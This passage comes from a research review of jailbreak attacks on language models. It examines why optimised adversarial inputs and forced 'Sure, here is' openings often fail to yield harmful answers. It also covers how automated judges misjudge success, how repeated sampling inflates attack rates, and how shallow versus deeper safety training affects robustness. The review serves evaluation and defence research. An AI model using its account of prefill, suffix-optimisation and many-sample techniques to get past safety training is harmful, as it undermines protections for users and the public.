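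The same shift appeared as the loss fell. Direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Lowering the loss therefore made the opening more likely, as it must mathematically, but did little to improve the rest of the response. With a failure rate just above 80%, low-loss inputs could still succeed up to twice as often as the average input. Differences between the models could also explain part of the shift. If Gemma-2 tended to have lower losses than Llama-2, the pooled responses would include fewer refusals at low loss even if the loss made no difference within either model.

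The forced opening avoids this problem because every model starts from the same text. It eliminated direct refusals, but success was not much higher than with the optimised inputs, because the models still gave incomplete and unfaithful answers. Zhu and colleagues do not count these failures as exposure bias.

Exposure bias within the opening can't cause these failures, because the model continues from exactly the history used to calculate the loss. The comparison is imperfect, because Zhu and colleagues appear to have forced the opening on the plain requests, without the optimised text that also influences the continuation. Forcing the opening on each failed input would show how many of those failures it reverses.

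Exposure bias could still cause trouble after the opening, once the model is continuing from its own words. Forcing a longer opening would test this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat continued from the first tokens of harmful answers that another model had written. The attack success rate was 42% with five tokens, 52% with ten, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40. If the model's own words were the main obstacle, more reference text should have kept helping, but going from 20 tokens to 40 made almost no difference. Forty tokens are only the beginning of a full answer, so the result doesn't rule out a problem much further on.

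These rates are far above those that Zhu and colleagues found with a forced opening. One likely reason is that Qi and colleagues forced the start of an actual answer, while the opening Zhu and colleagues used, "Sure, here is" followed by the request, adds nothing to what the user already wrote. The judges also differed, since Qi and colleagues relied on GPT-4 rather than hand labels. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports high success with forced openings on recent open-weight models. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the two results are not directly comparable because Struppek and colleagues used automated judges and counted a request as a success if any of several tries worked.

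When Zhu and colleagues kept the optimisation method but targeted different openings, success rose considerably on all four models. This further supports the second explanation in the table. However, the new openings were also easier to reach, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from what the models wrote afterwards.

### How far judges can account for the gap

People labelled the 800 responses, so errors by automated judges can't explain the high failure rate at low loss. Such errors can distort the results of other studies, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

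Human reviewers found that about 10% of the attacks on Gemma-2 had succeeded, while automated judges gave rates as high as nearly 40%. If a judge with that rate counted every real success, it also counted about a third of the failures as successes, and three quarters of the successes it reported were false. The judges overestimated success less on Llama-2, whose failures were mostly direct refusals. Zhu and colleagues think this is because developers built the judges around the responses of older models, which mostly either refused or complied fully.

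An error of this kind can make the loss seem to predict success better than it does. Suppose every 100 responses to high-loss inputs include 70 refusals, 20 incomplete or unfaithful answers and 10 real successes, while every 100 responses to low-loss inputs include 10 refusals, 78 incomplete or unfaithful answers and 12 real successes. A judge that accepts every success and a third of the incomplete or unfaithful answers, but no refusals, would give success rates of about 17% and 38%, when the real rates are 10% and 12%. Replacing this judge with human readers would widen the gap between low loss and success.

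Other judges make the opposite mistake and miss harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority verdict of human readers on 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier recognised 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. For the other three judges, all general-purpose language models, 81% to 94% of the flagged responses were harmful, but they recognised only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. A judge that misses most successes can easily make a low-loss input that worked look like a failure.

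Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same responses to optimised inputs, 520 from Llama-2 and 520 from Llama-3. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. Human labels gave 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a difference easily explained by chance. But the HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 the higher rate (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%).

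The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 39 of the 48 responses that the human reader counted as successes were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. When success is this rare, a judge can agree with people about nearly every response and still be unreliable about which inputs worked. For example, a list of refusal phrases found 41 of the 48 successes but wrongly counted 27 other responses as successes. Any test of whether the successful inputs had a lower loss would then use a set in which two in five were wrong.

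Some of these disagreements come from different definitions. A phrase list counts every non-refusal as a success, whereas Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence for some requests, such as those for fake news. For others, such as requests about weapons, they accepted a response that gave steps even if the steps would not work. Zhu and colleagues wanted realistic answers, so they would presumably have rejected some of those responses. Wan and colleagues also had a single reader label the responses, and that reader notes that claims about unfamiliar subjects are hard to judge.

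*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result, with several well-known judges doing only slightly better than chance against human labels. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had marked as harmful, which excluded nearly all plain refusals. A judge that is close to guessing on these difficult cases may still be accurate over all responses, but such cases make up a growing share of newer models' output at low loss.

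### What optimisation changes in the responses

Optimising an attack may make a model refuse less often or make its other answers more harmful, and a single verdict per input can't distinguish these effects. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, July 2025) separated them by sampling many responses at each step of several attacks. The study used 100 harmful requests and four open models, and an automated judge scored each response from 0 for harmless to 1 for most harmful. The scores tended to cluster: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5.

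The chance of success is then a product of two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful answer, given no refusal)

In the most closely examined attack, on Llama-3.1, optimisation mostly raised the share of responses without a refusal and hardly changed how many of those responses were harmful, as a proportion. For example, if the share without a refusal rises from 10% to 60%, and 30% of those responses are harmful both before and after, the attack's success rate rises from 3% to 18%.

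This differs slightly from what Zhu and colleagues found. In their data, refusals fell while overall success barely changed, so the share of harmful answers among responses that weren't refusals must have fallen. The difference may come from the models or from the use of human labels in one study and an automated judge in the other. Beyer and colleagues also tracked individual attacks as they progressed, while Zhu and colleagues compared the final losses of separate attacks.

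Human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also stayed roughly flat as optimisation went on. People rated only responses that a judge had already flagged, so this is mainly evidence about the second factor, and it is consistent with what Beyer and colleagues found about that factor.

The choice of target is probably not the only reason that attacks do little to make compliant answers more harmful. A loss on "Sure, here is" rewards an input only for getting past the refusal, and Beyer and colleagues expected this to be the explanation. But they saw nearly the same pattern in an attack whose objective also used a judge's scores for full responses, which should have made compliant answers more harmful if the target opening were the only problem. They leave the cause open. The second objective still included affirmative target responses, which may partly explain the result. An input may also have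 less influence on the quality of an answer than on whether the model refuses.

Exposure bias doesn't fit this pattern well either. If it were the main cause, inputs would fail because the model departs from the target opening, and answers would mostly be harmful when the model keeps to that opening. The large number of incomplete and irrelevant answers at every stage of the attack is evidence against this explanation.

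### One response or many

The number of responses per input changes the results a great deal. After full optimisation with the usual target, Beyer and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Model | One response | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |

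Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response per request and less safe with 50. The table also shows that the chance of a harmful response varies between requests. If every response from Gemma had a 20% chance of being harmful, 50 attempts at a request would almost always produce at least one harmful response. But 13% of the requests produced none, so the chance must have been far lower for those.

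Many inputs that fail once would therefore succeed in another sample, and some of the low-loss failures in earlier studies may be of this kind. But making 50 attempts raises the success rate whatever the cause of the failures, and it also gives the judge 50 chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses has a 64% chance of flagging at least one out of 50. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on very many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for such errors and the lowest afterwards.

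To isolate the effect of decoding, researchers would need to compare the greedy response to each input with the average result over many samples of the same input. Two studies come close, but they use ordinary harmful requests rather than optimised inputs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 such requests to four models, with four temperatures and five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts in different runs. At a temperature of 1, the verdict changed with the seed alone for 13% to 24% of requests.

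Even with greedy decoding, 5% to 12% of the verdicts changed between runs. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. A single greedy response is therefore slightly less conclusive than it seems, even about greedy decoding.

The average success rate changed much less than the individual verdicts. In Larsen's data, compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, possibly because the responses became less coherent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of decoding settings on 100 harmful requests. The average success rate for a single response was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures. Individual requests tended to succeed nearly always or nearly never at low temperatures, but many fell in between as the temperature rose.

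So decoding can explain why one low-loss input fails and a similar one succeeds, but on this evidence it is unlikely to explain a 90% failure rate. Its effect may be larger with optimised inputs, because Larsen found that verdicts were least stable on requests with which a model sometimes complied, and partly successful optimisation creates such requests.

### Why the first tokens can decide a refusal

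The difference between failures at the first word and failures after the opening depends on how developers train models to refuse. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests. When the researchers began its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85% to 1%.

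Given the start of a refusal, a base model will usually continue it as a refusal, because that is the pattern in its training text. Safety training can therefore achieve a low rate of harmful answers by making the first few words of a refusal likely and changing little else. To test whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues ran the base and chat models over the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. They call this shallow safety alignment.

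Training examples rarely include a response that starts to comply and then stops, because people who write refusals for models refuse from the first word. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it rewards or penalises what the model itself writes. Once the model reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never produces a compliant opening, so it is almost never penalised for what would follow one.

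Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an argument about the size of the training signal. With the teacher-forced loss, the signal that raises the score of the correct token is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 0.1 as the first word of the response, the signal is 0.9. If a later word of the refusal has a probability of 0.99, the signal is 0.01, and training barely changes the model at that position. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this, on the assumption that later tokens become almost certain. In the two base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than in the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete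 Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal concentrated at early positions.

Shallow alignment resembles exposure bias in the original sense because both involve histories missing from training. Safety training covers responses that begin with a refusal and almost none that begin by complying. A model with almost no training in refusing after "Sure, here is" should tend to carry on and comply, so this gap should make attacks more likely to succeed once the model has written the target opening. It can't explain why models write the opening and then fail to answer.

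### What deeper safety training changes

Qi and colleagues also tried to fill the gap by continuing to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the cases, the model had to produce the refusal after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and in the rest it had to refuse from the start. They added ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The method resembles DAgger in that it teaches the model the right action in a situation that standard training would not have shown it.

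| Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised inputs, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised inputs, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

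The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the training changed the model's predictions deeper into the response. The model became only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older model, the share of responses that the evaluator preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

After the extra training, forced openings lost almost all their effect, as expected, since the model had been trained on very similar cases. Optimised inputs still worked nearly one time in five. Their success rate alone doesn't show whether the training made the target opening less likely or the continuation safer, and some of the improvement may simply come from more training on refusals.

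Training a model to recover after it writes the opening makes the loss on that opening a worse guide to attack success, to the extent that the continuation becomes safer. A model without this training was never taught to change course after the opening, whereas a model with it may write the same opening and then recover. This would explain the contrast between Llama-2 and the newer models in the data of Zhu and colleagues, although they only infer that the newer models received this kind of training.

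In the sampling study by Beyer and colleagues, the fourth model had received this deeper training but still produced at least one harmful response in 50 attempts for 52% of the requests. They suspect that the model learned to recover only from compliant answers like those in its training data. More recent work extends the effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers and reports a rise from 3.3 to 9.0 between positions 20 and 100, averaged over three models. These models also resisted forced openings better than models with standard preference training.

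### A diffusion language model

LLaDA, a diffusion language model, doesn't write from left to right, so it might seem to offer a test without exposure bias. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, found that the loss did not reliably rank inputs by attack success on this model.

But models like LLaDA have their own mismatch between training and use. *MDPO* (2025) describes it for LLaDA, and Pei and colleagues report measuring it. So if the loss fails to predict attack success on LLaDA, exposure bias is still one possible reason.

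LLaDA's loss is also less exact because it is estimated by masking many random sets of tokens, so chance can change which of two inputs appears to have the lower loss. Neyroud and Corley used the base version of the model for their final experiments and tested only 50 requests. Many of the failed responses were repetitive, meaningless or unrelated to the request. A chat model with ordinary safety training would be much less likely to produce such responses.
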